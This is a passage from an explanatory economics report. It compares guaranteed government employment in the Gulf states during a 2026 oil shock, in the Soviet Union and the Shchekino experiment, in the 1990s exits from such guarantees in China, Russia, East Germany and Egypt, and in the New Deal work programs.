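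Private-sector hiring quotas and wage top-ups still leave government jobs with better pay and conditions, so citizens may keep a private job only until a government post comes up. The IMF therefore recommends bringing public pay and conditions closer to private ones. A more radical proposal would replace surplus public jobs with an equal cash grant to every adult citizen.

### What citizens gained

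Hiring citizens in large numbers made more sense when oil income first arrived than it does now. The Gulf states had few schools, hospitals or trained officials, so governments had to build an administration almost from nothing, and each new teacher or nurse could make a large difference. Government jobs also gave families a secure income, which helped them plan and educate their children. By 2025, more than a third of employed Kuwaitis held university degrees, The Times Kuwait reports. The government could have paid for education without hiring so many graduates, but the prospect of a secure job gave families a reason to keep their children in school.

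Public jobs have been especially important for women. The June 2025 pay figures imply that women made up about 58 percent of the employed Kuwaitis covered. Women earned an average of 1,356 dinars across all sectors but only 1,112 in private firms. The gap was smaller for men, who averaged 1,865 dinars across all sectors and 1,654 in private firms. Government jobs, which offer short hours and secure contracts, may also be easier than private ones to combine with raising children, and more acceptable to conservative families.

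It is harder to say how many of these women would otherwise have had no paid work. Women's education improved over the same period, and many might have found private jobs if public ones had not been so attractive. Not all women benefit from the system, and those who wait longest for a post gain the least. According to the World Bank's *Kuwait*, a country note from April 2026, nearly 30 percent of young women in the labor force were unemployed, compared with 15.1 percent of young people as a whole.

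Steady salaries also protect citizens from swings in the oil market. Kuwait's economy shrank by 1.7 percent in 2023 and 2.6 percent in 2024, largely because the country cut oil production under an agreement with other exporters. The non-oil economy still grew in both years. Public salaries are one likely reason, since civil servants earned the same however much oil the country sold. Bank lending also supported household spending.

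### The 2026 war

The war that began on February 28, 2026 disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil, and Kuwait's oil exports stopped. The government had budgeted for monthly income of about 1.1 billion dinars from oil and 0.3 billion from other sources. Without the oil revenue, its current income could cover less than a quarter of staff costs, which alone came to 1.3 billion a month.

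In October, the IMF forecast that Kuwait's economy would shrink by 16.7 percent in 2026 and Qatar's by 15.6 percent (IANS, *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites*, 2026). It expected Kuwait's economy to grow by 17.1 percent in 2027, which would still leave output about 2.5 percent below its 2025 level. It forecast that the combined economy of the six Gulf monarchies would shrink by 4.8 percent in 2026 (Nagraj, *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*, 2026).

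Savings let the richest governments delay cutting salaries. Alhurra's *Gulf States Tighten Their Belts* reports that the Kuwait Investment Authority holds more than 1 trillion dollars. That would cover about 20 years of the state's staff costs at the budgeted rate, but much of it is in long-term investments, and spending it would leave less for later generations. Bahrain is far more exposed, with public debt of about 127 percent of GDP in 2025.

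The spending cuts reported by August fell mainly on things other than government salaries. Qatar cut the budgets of several government departments by up to 30 percent and foreign aid by about 85 percent. The Kuwaiti economist Mohammed Al-Qattan told Alhurra that Kuwait could start by postponing projects, which would not directly affect salaries. In Saudi Arabia, oil activity fell by 24.7 percent in the second quarter from a year earlier, while government activity grew by 0.9 percent, according to Deloitte's *MEcon Monthly Report July 2026* (2026).

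In September, Kuwait's education ministry began a restructuring that would end the employment of 7,019 teachers and save 42 million dinars, according to Arab Times' *7,019 Teachers Face Termination as Kuwait Moves to Cut KD 42 Million* (2026). That is about 6,000 dinars per teacher. If the saving is annual, each teacher costs about 500 dinars a month, less than a third of the average government salary for a Kuwaiti. This suggests that many of the teachers are foreigners, whose jobs the government can cut without breaking its promise of jobs for citizens.

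In February, before the war, Kuwait's growing deficit was pushing the government toward hiring fewer people and adjusting allowances, but political resistance hindered deeper pay reform, according to The New Arab's *Kuwait mulls new taxes to lower its growing budget deficit*. The war made the savings more urgent, but cuts to citizens' pay also became more painful because other sources of income were shrinking.

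Oman came through the war relatively unscathed, and Sergie (2026), in *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock*, notes that it had carried out economic reforms beforehand. Oman also has ports outside the Strait of Hormuz, so it could keep exporting when Kuwait could not. Its resilience therefore can't be credited entirely to the reforms, let alone to its larger share of citizens in private work.

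Private jobs would not necessarily have protected citizens elsewhere either. Many Gulf construction, supply and consulting firms depend on government contracts, so their employees can lose their jobs when governments postpone projects. Al-Qattan warned that Kuwaiti firms would then hire fewer citizens, and that more people would apply for government jobs just as the government had less money to pay them.

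## How did socialist economies keep everyone employed, and at what cost?

In the Gulf, oil paid for undemanding government jobs and foreigners did most of the other work. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies had to make most of what they consumed with their own workers, but they also found jobs for nearly everyone. The Soviet government stopped paying unemployment benefits in October 1930 and from then on maintained that socialism had abolished unemployment. By the 1960s, factory managers were complaining that they could not find enough workers, although many already employed more than they needed.

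### Why factories ran short of workers

The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained how an economy could have a shortage and a surplus of workers at the same time. His account starts with the soft budget constraint, an enterprise's expectation that the state will cover its losses. A private firm that keeps losing money eventually has to close, but the manager of a state factory could expect a subsidy, a tax break or an easy loan. The manager also answered to superiors who cared mostly about output.

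Suppose one more worker costs a factory 150 rubles a month and adds 100 rubles of output. A private owner would not hire that worker, but a state manager who is behind on the plan and does not fear losses would. The manager would also seek more steel, machinery and new buildings, even when they cost more than they add. When every manager does this, the only limits are the physical supply of people and materials and the planners' willingness to refuse requests.

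Planners added to the demand for labor by setting targets that the available workers could not meet. McAuley (1997), in *Social Policy and the Labor Market in Russia During Transition*, attributes Soviet full employment more to these overambitious targets than to any employment policy. Schroeder (1987), in *Managing Labour Shortages in the Soviet Union*, points out that a labor shortage exists only relative to funded plans. If planners had correctly predicted the number of workers and how much each would produce, there would have been no general shortage.

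For decades, factories could hire peasants leaving the land and women who had worked at home. Kornai found that a larger share of people worked in socialist countries than in capitalist countries at the same level of development, and women accounted for much of the difference. Once most of these people had jobs, factories had to hire workers away from one another. Poland had more than 90 vacancies for every job seeker, according to Nintil's *The Soviet Union*, an essay that draws on Kornai and a 1989 book by J. L. Porket.

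A manager who cannot count on finding workers has good reason to keep spare ones, a practice known as labor hoarding. Suppose a town has ten factories. Each needs 90 workers in a normal week and 100 when it has to catch up after late deliveries. If only one factory is catching up at any time, the town needs 910 workers. But no manager expects to find ten people at short notice, so each tries to keep 100 all year. If the town has 980 workers, the factories will report 20 vacancies while 70 of their workers have nothing necessary to do.

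Kornai used the term "unemployment on the job" for workers who were employed but had too little to do. No manager could end it alone, because one who let ten people go would lose them to other factories and miss the production target in the next busy week.

In Kornai's view, socialist governments guaranteed everyone a job only after the drive for growth had used up the spare workers and brought full employment. Once they had made the guarantee, they could not take it back.

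### Full employment as a goal

The economist Philip Hanson also saw Soviet full employment as a by-product, and called it "serendipitous". Granick (1979), in *Labor Markets in the USSR*, argued instead that Soviet leaders after the Second World War pursued it deliberately. They wanted less unemployment than Western governments accepted as "full employment", in every year and not just on average. They also wanted low inflation, and they wanted workers to be able to keep their present jobs for as long as they liked. Granick thought they gave up productivity to achieve these goals.

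Granick doubted that factories would hire without limit, because each had to keep its total pay within a limit called the wage fund. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers and a wage fund of 150,000 rubles a month. If it hires 50 more people without raising output, average pay falls from 150 rubles to about 143, and the existing staff would probably object.

In Granick's account, workers were willing to lose some bonus pay for a year if the pace of work became easier for good. A factory that raised its productivity could pay more that year, but most of the gain disappeared from the next year's wage fund, so workers had little reason to make an extra effort they would have to keep up after the reward was gone. Granick quotes a Soviet citizen who told the journalist Hedrick Smith, "They pretend to pay us and we pretend to work." Because workers accepted this trade, factories could take on people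 they hardly needed when a neighboring factory stopped hiring.

### Testing the two accounts

If a labor shortage alone kept people employed, we would expect employers to have hired almost anyone who applied, and jobs to have been less secure where workers were plentiful. If leaders also valued job security for its own sake, we would expect them to have protected people's current jobs even when those people could easily have found others.

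In 1973, Soviet employers turned away about 26 percent of the job seekers whom labor offices sent to fill reported vacancies. Granick takes this as evidence that factories had limited money for wages, though some of these applicants may have lacked the right skills. Unlimited bidding for workers should also have pushed up wages and prices, yet by Western calculations Soviet inflation was only 1 to 3 percent a year. Low inflation is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because price controls can lead to shortages instead of higher prices, as they did in the 1980s.

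The treatment of redundant workers supports Granick more clearly. Law and custom made dismissals very rare, and an enterprise that no longer needed someone had to find that person another position. In 1965 and again in 1969, the Soviet economist E. Manevich proposed that special agencies find these positions instead and that the state support workers between jobs. With so many vacancies, few people would have needed support for long, but the government did not adopt the proposal. The reason may have been ideology more than concern for workers, since paying the benefit would have meant admitting that socialism had unemployment.

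Job security could also have resulted from the labor shortage, because managers who expect to need workers do not dismiss them. Against the Current's *Perestroika and the Working Class* attributes the rarity of layoffs mainly to the shortage. The best place to test the two accounts would be a region with plenty of spare labor, such as Soviet Central Asia. If factories there kept people they did not need and could easily have replaced, a shortage could not be the reason.

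The accounts are compatible if they apply to different periods. Shortage could have produced full employment, and leaders could then have defended it at some cost.

### Unemployment and surplus staff

Some people were always between jobs, although no office registered them as unemployed. Including them, Nintil puts Soviet unemployment at less than 5 percent.

Many workers left their jobs each year even though unemployment was low. Granick reports that about 19 percent of industrial workers quit annually and that about 30 percent of the labor force left their jobs for any reason. Because so many people left and so few were out of work at any time, most of those who wanted another job must have found one quickly. *Why labour hoarding may be rational* (Namazie, 2003) cites estimates that annual turnover fell from around 20 percent in the mid-1960s to 15 percent by the mid-1980s.

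Workers changed jobs, but factory records from 1985 onward show that Soviet Russia created and eliminated industrial jobs at very low rates, and that the few shifts of jobs between factories had little to do with which factories were more productive. When someone quit, the factory usually tried to fill the same post.

Porket estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the Soviet workforce was surplus, meaning that enterprises could have done the same work without them, using the technology they already had. Such estimates depend heavily on the method. At a chemical combine in Shchekino, a town south of Moscow, about 6,800 workers lost 1,276 working hours a day in 1966, or 11 minutes each, which is little more than 2 percent of an eight-hour day. Yet when the government gave the combine a reason to cut staff, its managers eliminated 1,039 posts, or 15 percent, within four years. A petrochemical plant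 in Bashkiria that tried a similar scheme cut 10.7 percent of its posts within a few months.

Counting lost hours misses people who are busy with work that others could take over. Counting the posts a factory gives up may exaggerate the surplus, because the remaining staff do more work for more pay and new machines replace some people. Neither method counts people in jobs below their training. In 1975, about a third of the technical-college graduates working in Soviet industry had manual jobs.

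### The duty to work

Soviet citizens had both a right and a duty to work. Until 1956, workers could not legally quit without their manager's permission. Between 1957 and 1961, most of the Soviet republics adopted laws against "parasitism", which made it an offense to live without "socially useful" work. Nintil reports that people could be punished after four months without such a job. At the extreme, according to Granick, the authorities could banish offenders to areas with work camps.

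Milder pressures took effect sooner. Unemployed workers received no unemployment benefit, and those out of a job for more than three weeks lost their record of "uninterrupted service", which affected their social security benefits. Granick thinks this pressure helped keep unemployment low by discouraging people from holding out for work that suited their training. Married mothers faced less of this pressure, and some stayed at home when they could find only jobs below their qualifications.

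Under compulsion, the reservation wage also understates what people lose by working. Someone who would otherwise need 120 rubles a month to give up time at home might accept 80 to avoid prosecution. Their time at home is still worth 120 to them, so using 80 for *r* would understate the waste by 40 rubles a month.

Workers also depended on their employers for much more than pay. Enterprises provided workers and their families with health care, childcare, cheap meals and often housing. Managers could reward a valued worker with a better apartment or the use of a country house, which helped them get around centrally set wages. Moving to another city required a residence permit and somewhere to live.

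These services were expensive. Russian firms spent about 4.1 percent of GDP on them in 1992, just after the Soviet Union broke up, according to figures cited by Namazie. In 1993 they cost industrial firms as much as 20 percent of their wage bill, whereas Polish industry had spent no more than 10 percent on comparable social funds in 1989. McAuley notes that the fear of losing such services may have kept workers from changing jobs. But 15 to 20 percent of workers changed jobs every year, so the tie cannot have been strong for everyone. It probably mattered most to families who already had an apartment and a kindergarten place.

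### The Shchekino experiment

In August 1967, the Soviet government began an experiment at the Shchekino combine to see whether a factory could produce more with fewer people. A typical factory's wage fund depended on the size of its staff, so a manager who cut 100 posts also lost the money for them. The government fixed Shchekino's fund at its 1967 level from 1968 to 1970. If the combine cut 100 posts that each paid 100 rubles a month, it could spend the 10,000 rubles a month it saved on higher pay for the people who took over the work, and on local development.

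Managers cut posts mostly by combining jobs. In the water supply shop, electricians also worked as drivers. In the methanol shop, workers proposed that everyone learn to watch more than one control panel. This freed some of them to look after the equipment outside, so the shop could give up eight people. New work standards eliminated another 240 posts across the combine by 1971. Several thousand workers had no set standards when the experiment began.

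The combine could not simply dismiss people, so it moved 501 of the workers into vacancies elsewhere on the site and sent 220 to a new synthetic-fiber factory nearby. Those who stayed and took on extra duties received an average bonus of about 15 rubles. The combine also used the savings to raise the earnings of 2,217 fitters to the level of machine operators' earnings, because skilled fitters had been leaving for operators' jobs that needed less training but paid up to 20 percent more.

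The combine's director, Petr Sharov, reported that output per worker rose by 226 percent in four years. The staff cuts can account for only a small part of that, because output per worker would have risen by just 18 percent if all 1,039 people had left the combine and output had stayed the same. For Sharov's figure to be right, total output must have grown to more than two and a half times its earlier level, and the combine was installing new equipment and adding products during these years. The fall in lost time, from 1,276 hours a day to 363, is better evidence that work itself had changed.

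The Communist Party's Central Committee recommended the method to other enterprises in 1969. By 1978, about 9,600 enterprises and production associations, with more than 15 million workers, used some version of it. Their productivity rose by 5.5 percent that year, compared with 3.6 percent in industry as a whole, though they may have differed from other enterprises in other ways. They cut only about 1.2 percent of their staff, or a little over 180,000 posts, whereas Shchekino had cut almost 4 percent a year.

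Soviet officials blamed the regulations, and Arnot notes in *The Shchekino Experiment and the Logic of Soviet Planning* that their efforts to revive the method in the 1970s concentrated on the rules for introducing it. Arnot's earlier thesis, *The Shchekino Experiment* (1985), argued that the method had a more basic problem, because its first gains came from making workers less secure, which was bound to have less effect over time. Arnot also thought that the method clashed with central planning and eventually harmed the enterprises that used it. Kornai's account suggests one way it could have harmed them, because a factory that has given up its spare workers cannot catch up when supplies arrive late.

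Granick thought leaders held the method back to protect full employment. A factory that could keep the savings from a smaller staff for years would stop hiring workers that nearby factories did not need. The combine's workers also gained little, as their average earnings rose only 2.3 percentage points a year faster than those in industry as a whole.

Orekhovsky and Varkhotov (2026), in *Thought and Real Soviet Economic Experiments*, add that experiments like Shchekino showed the advantages of capitalist methods, a conclusion incompatible with official economic theory. They also criticize the Soviet habit of treating a successful experiment as a best practice for everyone to copy. Shchekino was unusually well placed because it belonged to a favored, expanding industry in a region short of workers, and a new factory next door needed staff. A textile mill in a town with no other employer would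 have had nowhere to send the people it released.

The government's support for the method also counts against the strictest version of Granick's argument, that leaders guaranteed people their existing jobs. At Shchekino, leaders let managers cut posts as long as the displaced workers got other jobs. They seem to have cared more about keeping everyone employed than about keeping people in the same job.

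### The cost in productivity

If 10 to 15 percent of workers were surplus, the rest could have produced the same output without them, and output per worker would have been 11 to 18 percent higher. That is a large loss, but it affects the level of output more than its growth. Overstaffing slows growth only while the surplus share is rising, so a factory where 15 percent of workers are always surplus can still grow as fast as one with no surplus.

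Western estimates put Soviet economic growth at roughly 5 percent a year in the 1950s and about 2 percent by the early 1980s. Overstaffing alone probably doesn't explain this slowdown. To do so, it would have had to absorb another 3 percent of the workforce every year, or about a quarter of it within a decade, and Porket's estimate of the total surplus is only about half that. Part of the slowdown came from a shortage of new workers rather than from inefficiency. Granick expected the labor force to grow by only about 0.4 percent a year in the 1980s and early 1990s.

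Job security may have done more harm by keeping people in old industries. McAuley argues that full employment and labor hoarding made it hard to build up new industries quickly, which added to the Soviet Union's difficulty adopting new technology. This loss can grow every year that a socialist economy keeps workers in place while other countries move theirs into more productive work.

But managers had reasons to avoid new technology even when they had enough workers. Stopping a production line to install better machines could mean missing that year's target, and no competitor would take the factory's customers if it did nothing. Planners also fixed prices for long periods, and enterprises could choose among some ten million kinds of goods, so they tended to produce what suited their targets rather than what customers wanted. If employees had worked harder, they would have produced more of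 the wrong goods.

Granick argued that even fixed prices were a result of job security, because the state could not guarantee people their existing jobs if it let prices move freely. If he was right, job security cost much more than the wages of surplus staff. But planners also fixed prices for a simpler reason, to hold down inflation, and Granick counted low inflation among the leaders' goals.

Official output also leaves out some of the private work people did with the energy they saved at their official jobs. Many repaired cars and apartments in the evenings, sometimes with materials stolen from work. The state's household services, from laundry to car repair, came to only 25 rubles per person in 1975. Private work filled some of the gap, so the country did not lose all the effort that people held back at work.

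No one has established exactly how much each of these causes contributed to the slowdown, and they reinforced one another. Unreliable supplies gave managers a reason to hoard workers, and hoarding left fewer workers for their suppliers. Shchekino did cut staff, but the direct cost of surplus staff is too small to explain most of the slowdown. Planning, prices and weak innovation probably contributed more, although job security made some of those problems worse.

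Cutting surplus staff would have raised national output only if the workers released had gone on to produce something useful. As long as other factories expected the state to cover their losses, many of those workers would have become surplus staff there.

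## What happened when guaranteed jobs were taken away?

In the 1990s, several governments stopped guaranteeing people jobs. China laid off millions of state workers while its private economy was growing quickly. In Russia most people kept their jobs, but their pay collapsed and often came months late. East Germany lost about a third of its jobs within three or four years, and western German taxpayers supported many of the people who had held them. Egypt never openly repealed its promise of a government job for graduates, but it made them wait longer and longer.

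| | China | Russia | East Germany | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Most layoffs within five years, after two decades of gradual reform | Pay collapsed from 1992, jobs declined slowly until 1998 | Three to four years | Decades |
| Numbers | About 27 million laid off from state firms | Employment down by less than 15 percent | About a third of all jobs | Few dismissals, but most later graduates got no post |
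| Compensation | Allowances and early pensions, with many gaps | Very low unemployment benefits | Western-style benefits, early pensions and retraining | None for people waiting |
| Effects on workers | Long spells out of work, early retirement, more saving | Real pay down by half or more | High unemployment, migration to the west | Unemployment and informal work among the young |
| Unrest | Many local protests over unpaid money | Strikes over late pay | Demonstrations and strikes against closures | No single cut to protest against |

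### China's layoffs

China began its market reforms in 1978, but state employment kept growing until the mid-1990s. Private firms and rural enterprises grew up alongside the state firms and undercut their prices. By 1995, about half the state firms were losing money, and the loans that kept them open threatened the banks. In September 1997, the Communist Party decided to "grasp the large and let go of the small". The state kept big firms in industries such as oil and electricity, and sold smaller ones or let them go bankrupt.

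Chinese state firms laid off more than 27 million people between 1997 and 2002, about 27 percent of their 1997 workforce, according to *Breaking the "Iron Rice Bowl"* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2017). State-firm employment fell by even more, from 112 million in 1996 to 72 million in 2002. That drop also includes people who retired and people whose firms became shareholding companies and were no longer counted as state firms.

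Most of those laid off became *xiagang*, roughly "stepped down from the post". They stopped working for the firm but stayed on its books for up to three years. *The Limited Job Prospects of Displaced Workers* (Betcherman and Blunch, 2012) notes that the firm had to pay them a living allowance and help them look for work. Many firms could not afford this support. In a 2002 survey of 66 cities, only 28 percent of *xiagang* workers received benefits, while 54 percent were working elsewhere. The official layoff figures therefore do not show how many people were out of work.

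Older workers often left the labor force for good. *Economic restructuring and retirement in urban China* (Giles 2009) used a 2001 survey of five cities to trace what happened to people who lost their jobs. Early pensions were available in 60 percent of cases where a woman left a state firm and 39 percent where a man did. No public support was available in 17 percent of the women's cases and 24 percent of the men's.

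Giles estimated that a married 40-year-old man with 12 years of schooling, no young children and no benefits had a 42 percent chance of finding work within a year of losing a state job. A similar woman had a 19 percent chance. An allowance cut the man's chance to 27 percent. An early pension cut it to about 10 percent, and the woman's to about 8 percent, even though pensioners could take a private job and keep their full pension.

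Some women therefore seem to have stayed at home because they could afford to. Having a child aged 18 to 22 raised a woman's chance of finding work from 19 to 30 percent, perhaps because she had college fees to pay. But even among displaced women without a pension, most did not find work within a year, although the economy was one of the fastest-growing in the world. They also had to compete with more than 100 million migrants from the countryside.

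China's urban unemployment rate averaged 3.9 percent between 1988 and 1995 and 10.9 percent between 2002 and 2009, according to *Long Run Trends in Unemployment and Labor Force Participation in China*. The official rate, which counted only people registered for benefits, was 4 percent in 2002. About 5 percent of the urban population was poor, but the share reached almost 17 percent in five northeastern cities that had run out of the coal or other resources their economies depended on. Laid-off workers there had few other employers, and moving meant giving up a cheap apartment.

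The layoffs also led people who kept their jobs to spend less and save more. A secure job had been a kind of insurance, and they were replacing it with savings. Hui He and colleagues compared state-firm households with the households of government employees, whose jobs remained safe. They included only people whom the state had assigned to their jobs, because cautious people might have chosen government work for its safety, which would distort the comparison. They estimated that the new risk of losing a job accounted for about 40 percent of the financial wealth that state-firm households built up between 1995 and 2002. Women and less educated workers, who were more likely to lose their jobs, saved more in response.

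Protests were common, especially in the northeast. In March 2002, laid-off workers besieged a subsidiary of the oil company PetroChina over their retirement packages. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee found that protesting workers in the northeastern province of Liaoning mostly demanded unpaid wages, pensions and severance pay. They usually protested against their own managers and local officials, and rarely joined workers from other factories.

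### Russia's unpaid workers

Unemployment in Russia rose less than forecast after reform began. In November 1991, the labor minister predicted that about 30 million people would lose their jobs in the first year, and forecasts of 25 percent unemployment were common. According to *Labor Market Adjustment* (Gimpelson and Kapeliushnikov, 2011), output fell by 40 percent between 1991 and 1998, but employment fell by less than 15 percent. Unemployment rose slowly and peaked at 13.3 percent. Firms dismissed no more than 2.5 percent of their staff in a year, and they kept hiring replacements for many of those who quit.

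Real wages fell by half to two-thirds over the decade, depending on the price measure. Output per worker fell by only about 29 percent, so pay fell much more than production could explain. But the wage figures probably overstate the fall in living standards. As McAuley points out, most shops were empty in late 1991, so wages could not have bought as much as official prices implied.

Employers rarely had to cut official wages to reduce what their workers' pay was worth. Prices jumped when the Russian government freed them in January 1992, and wages failed to keep up. Bonuses, which made up more than a quarter of the average wage bill, shrank when business was bad. Firms also put people on short hours or unpaid leave, and annual working time fell by 12 percent in five years. Many employers paid late. *How Late to Pay?* (Earle and Sabirianova 2002) reports that by the beginning of 1998, about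 66,100 firms owed their workers an average of three months' wages. By the middle of that year, about two-thirds of Russian employees were getting their pay late.

Earle and Sabirianova argue that late pay could itself keep workers at a firm, because they had little hope of collecting the debt after they left. If a worker lost three months' back pay by quitting, a job paying 20 percent more would take 15 months to make up for it, and the new employer might pay late too. They found that late pay was less likely to make workers quit in places where it was widespread, so employers there could keep paying late for years.

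Respondents in opinion polls rated late pay as a much bigger social problem than low pay. Families can plan around low pay, but not when they don't know whether they will be paid next week or next year.

Unemployment was hardly an alternative, because the average benefit was about a tenth of what a person needed to survive, according to *Reviving Dead Souls* (Standing, 1997). Standing also argued that official figures hid much of the job loss. Employment offices moved women into early retirement at 54, people on unpaid leave still counted as employed, and many others gave up looking for work. If as many people had stayed in the labor force in 1996 as in 1993, unemployment would have been 14.7 percent instead of 9.5. Even the higher figure was far below the 25 percent that experts had predicted.

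When growth returned, the labor market again adjusted mainly through pay. Output almost doubled between 1998 and 2008 and real wages tripled, but employment rose by only 7 or 8 percent. Established firms kept shrinking, so workers gradually left them for other kinds of work, without mass layoffs like China's.

### Deaths in single-industry towns

Male life expectancy in Russia fell from about 65 years in 1987 to 58 in 1995. Researchers have disagreed about how much economic reform contributed. The Soviet Union had built more than a thousand new towns, and many of them depended on one main employer for jobs, housing and health care. Reform might have done the most damage in these company towns.

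Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*, compared ten such towns where the main employer was privatised quickly with ten where it was privatised slowly. In the fast group, the state gave up at least 90 percent of the shares within two years. In the slow group, it gave up less than half in any two-year period. The researchers matched the towns on wages, health services and earlier death rates, and asked residents whether their parents, siblings and partners had died.

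Between 1992 and 1998, 10.6 percent of the men in the fast towns died, compared with 9.3 percent in the slow ones. After adjusting for age, education, drinking, smoking and other differences, the death rate was 13 percent higher in the fast towns, with a confidence interval of 1 to 26 percent. The results for women also suggested higher death rates in the fast towns, but most were too uncertain to count as evidence. The two groups of towns had similar death rates between 1985 and 1991, which makes it less likely that the fast towns were already unhealthier.

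In *Privatisation and mortality in Russia* (2017), Vlassov and Vishnevsky think the causal reading is too simple. The state at first banned the sale of some enterprises, and their towns may have kept privileged supplies of goods for longer. If so, those supplies, rather than slow privatization, may explain why residents lived longer. The similar death rates before 1992 cannot rule this out, since the privileges would have mattered most once other towns had lost theirs. Healthy young families may also have left the towns that privatized quickly. In an earlier dispute over national figures, Earle and Gehlbach's *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* found that small changes in method removed the link between privatization and deaths across countries. It also found no evidence of the link across Russian regions.

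Even if fast privatization caused deaths, it may not have done so by taking away jobs. About 13 percent of men in each group of towns did not work in the 1990s. If job losses explained the difference in deaths, we would expect a higher share in the fast towns. Lost services, unpaid wages or fear of dismissal could still have played a part. The study is therefore weak evidence about ending job guarantees, though it gives a reason to worry about towns where one employer provides almost everything.

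### East Germany

East Germany adopted the West German mark on July 1, 1990, and joined the Federal Republic three months later. Its factories lost their protected markets almost immediately. Employers converted wages one-for-one into West German marks, and unions then negotiated rapid increases toward western levels. By 1991, eastern workers earned roughly half as much as western workers but produced only about a third as much. The same output therefore cost about 50 percent more in wages in the east, and customers could now buy western goods instead.

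Employment in East Germany fell from about 9.7 million in 1989 to little more than 6 million by 1993. A government agency, the Treuhand, took over thousands of state firms and sold or closed them within about four years. No other case in this comparison lost so large a share of its jobs so quickly.

Unlike Russian workers, most East Germans who lost their jobs had a reliable income. West Germany's unemployment insurance and pension system covered them almost at once. The government also paid part of the wages of people on short hours, some of whom had no work to do, and put hundreds of thousands of others into early retirement, training or temporary public jobs. Transfers to the east were roughly 4 or 5 percent of western Germany's output each year.

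East Germans went through a severe shock despite the money. More than a million people moved west between 1989 and 1991, and annual births fell by more than half within five years. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated against closures in Leipzig and other cities in early 1991, and potash miners in Bischofferode went on hunger strike in 1993 to keep their mine open. East Germans also saved more as a precaution, and He and colleagues note that the effect was about as large as the one they found in China.

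Subsidizing wages might have kept more factories open. But many of their products no longer had buyers, and a subsidy large enough to save those jobs could have cost more than supporting the workers directly. The quick rise in wages made the choice harder, because some work that would have been worth doing at lower pay became too expensive.

### Egypt's lengthening queue

In the early 1960s, Egypt promised a government job to every university graduate, and it soon extended the promise to graduates of technical and vocational schools. As more young people stayed in education, the state could not afford to hire every graduate, so it hired more slowly than people applied.

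If 100,000 graduates join the queue each year and the government hires 60,000 in order of graduation, 400,000 people will be waiting after ten years. Someone who joins then will wait almost seven years. The promise is worth less each year, even though the government has not dismissed anyone or broken its promise in any particular case. In Egypt, the wait had passed ten years by the mid-1990s. Inflation also eroded public salaries, so graduates were waiting longer for jobs that paid less in real terms.

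This method protected citizens who already held public jobs but hurt those who could not get them. Many graduates took informal private jobs, with no contract or social insurance, while they waited for public ones. Others, especially women, stayed unemployed. The economist Ragui Assaad found in 1997 that public jobs offered a much larger advantage to women than to men, because private employers paid women so poorly. Women therefore had more reason to wait.

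Phasing out guaranteed jobs slowly can give families time to adjust, but only if they believe it is happening. Young Egyptians kept choosing diplomas that qualified them for government jobs because these were still formally promised. But in China, young people entering the labor force from 1992 onward knew not to count on a career in a state firm.

### Private employers and the cost of leaving

The harm depended more on whether workers were reliably compensated than on how quickly a country ended guaranteed jobs. East Germany moved faster than Russia but protected people's incomes much better. Egypt moved slowest of all, and a generation of graduates still suffered most of the harm. In both China and Russia, workers protested most about money they had been promised but had not received.

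China's delay helped because the government used it to phase in changes to pensions, housing and health insurance. Many older workers were also close enough to retirement to leave with a pension. But the delay was expensive, since banks kept lending to firms that could not repay them. In cities dominated by one industry, neither the delay nor the national boom prevented poverty.

Private hiring made it easier for China to cut guaranteed jobs, but the cuts did not depend on it. Private firms hired only some of the displaced workers, and pensions supported many of the rest. East Germany cut jobs with very little private hiring in the east because West Germany could pay for the cuts and offer work to those who moved. Russia had neither a growing private sector nor a solvent state, so most workers stayed in their jobs and accepted lower pay.

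Private hiring matters more for whether an exit saves money. Suppose a state firm pays a worker 1,000 dollars a month for work worth 600, so the job costs the state 400. If the firm closes the job and the state pays the worker a pension of 700, its cost rises by 300. If the firm closes 100 such jobs and the state stops the pension of anyone who finds other work, the state saves money only if at least 43 of the workers find jobs. If the work were worth only 200, each job would cost the state 800, and closing it would save money even if nobody found other work. Many East German factories were closer to this case.

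For the country as a whole, the pension is only a transfer. Closing the job makes the country richer if the worker's time is worth more than 600 dollars elsewhere, usually in another job. If no other employer wants the worker, that value, *r*, falls to the value of free time, and a job that would waste labor in a growing economy may waste none.

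## What did the New Deal work programs achieve?

In early 1933, about 14 million Americans were out of work, and private employers had jobs for few of them. Towns and counties still handled most relief, under laws modeled on the English poor laws. Applicants often had to swear a pauper's oath, and able-bodied men might have to chop wood to prove they were willing to work. By then many local governments were nearly bankrupt. Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, and within about two years the federal government was paying for jobs through five large programs.

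| Program | Years | Who got the jobs | Pay | Most people at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Relief Administration (FERA) | 1933–35 | People on local relief rolls | Whatever the family lacked, about $28 a month in 1934–35 | 2.5 million |
| Civil Works Administration (CWA) | November 1933–March 1934 | Half from relief rolls, half other unemployed people | About $15 a week at first | 4.3 million |
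| Public Works Administration (PWA) | 1933–43 | Mostly workers chosen by private contractors | Ordinary construction wages | Under 1 million |
| Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC) | 1933–42 | Unmarried young men | $30 a month plus food and housing | About 500,000 |
| Works Progress Administration (WPA) | 1935–43 | Mostly people from relief rolls, one per family | $54 a month on average | 3.3 million |

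### Relief grants and emergency jobs

FERA gave money to the states, which passed it on to local relief offices. An office estimated the least a family could live on, subtracted the family's income and supplied the difference. If a family needed $40 a month and had $12, it received $28. If its income rose by $5, its relief fell by $5. A relief worker paid 40 cents an hour would work 70 hours to earn the $28, then stop for the month. More than half of the families and single people on the emergency rolls received direct relief without working, partly because work projects were short of supervisors and money for materials.

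The Public Works Administration (PWA) paid private contractors to build large public works. Roosevelt's officials hoped it would create many jobs in the winter of 1933–34, but few plans were ready and legal difficulties delayed it, so they set up the Civil Works Administration (CWA) to fill the gap. By mid-January, about two months after it began, the CWA employed more than 4.2 million people (WPA, 1946).

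The CWA paid unskilled workers at least 40 cents an hour in the South and 50 cents in the North, for up to 30 hours a week, whatever their families' needs. When money ran short in January, officials cut hours, and average pay fell to about $11 a week. The program closed that spring after spending about $950 million. Its crews had repaired or built about 255,000 miles of road and worked on 60,000 public buildings, half of them schools. Much of this was repair work that needed little design, so the CWA could hire much faster than the PWA.

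### How the WPA hired and paid

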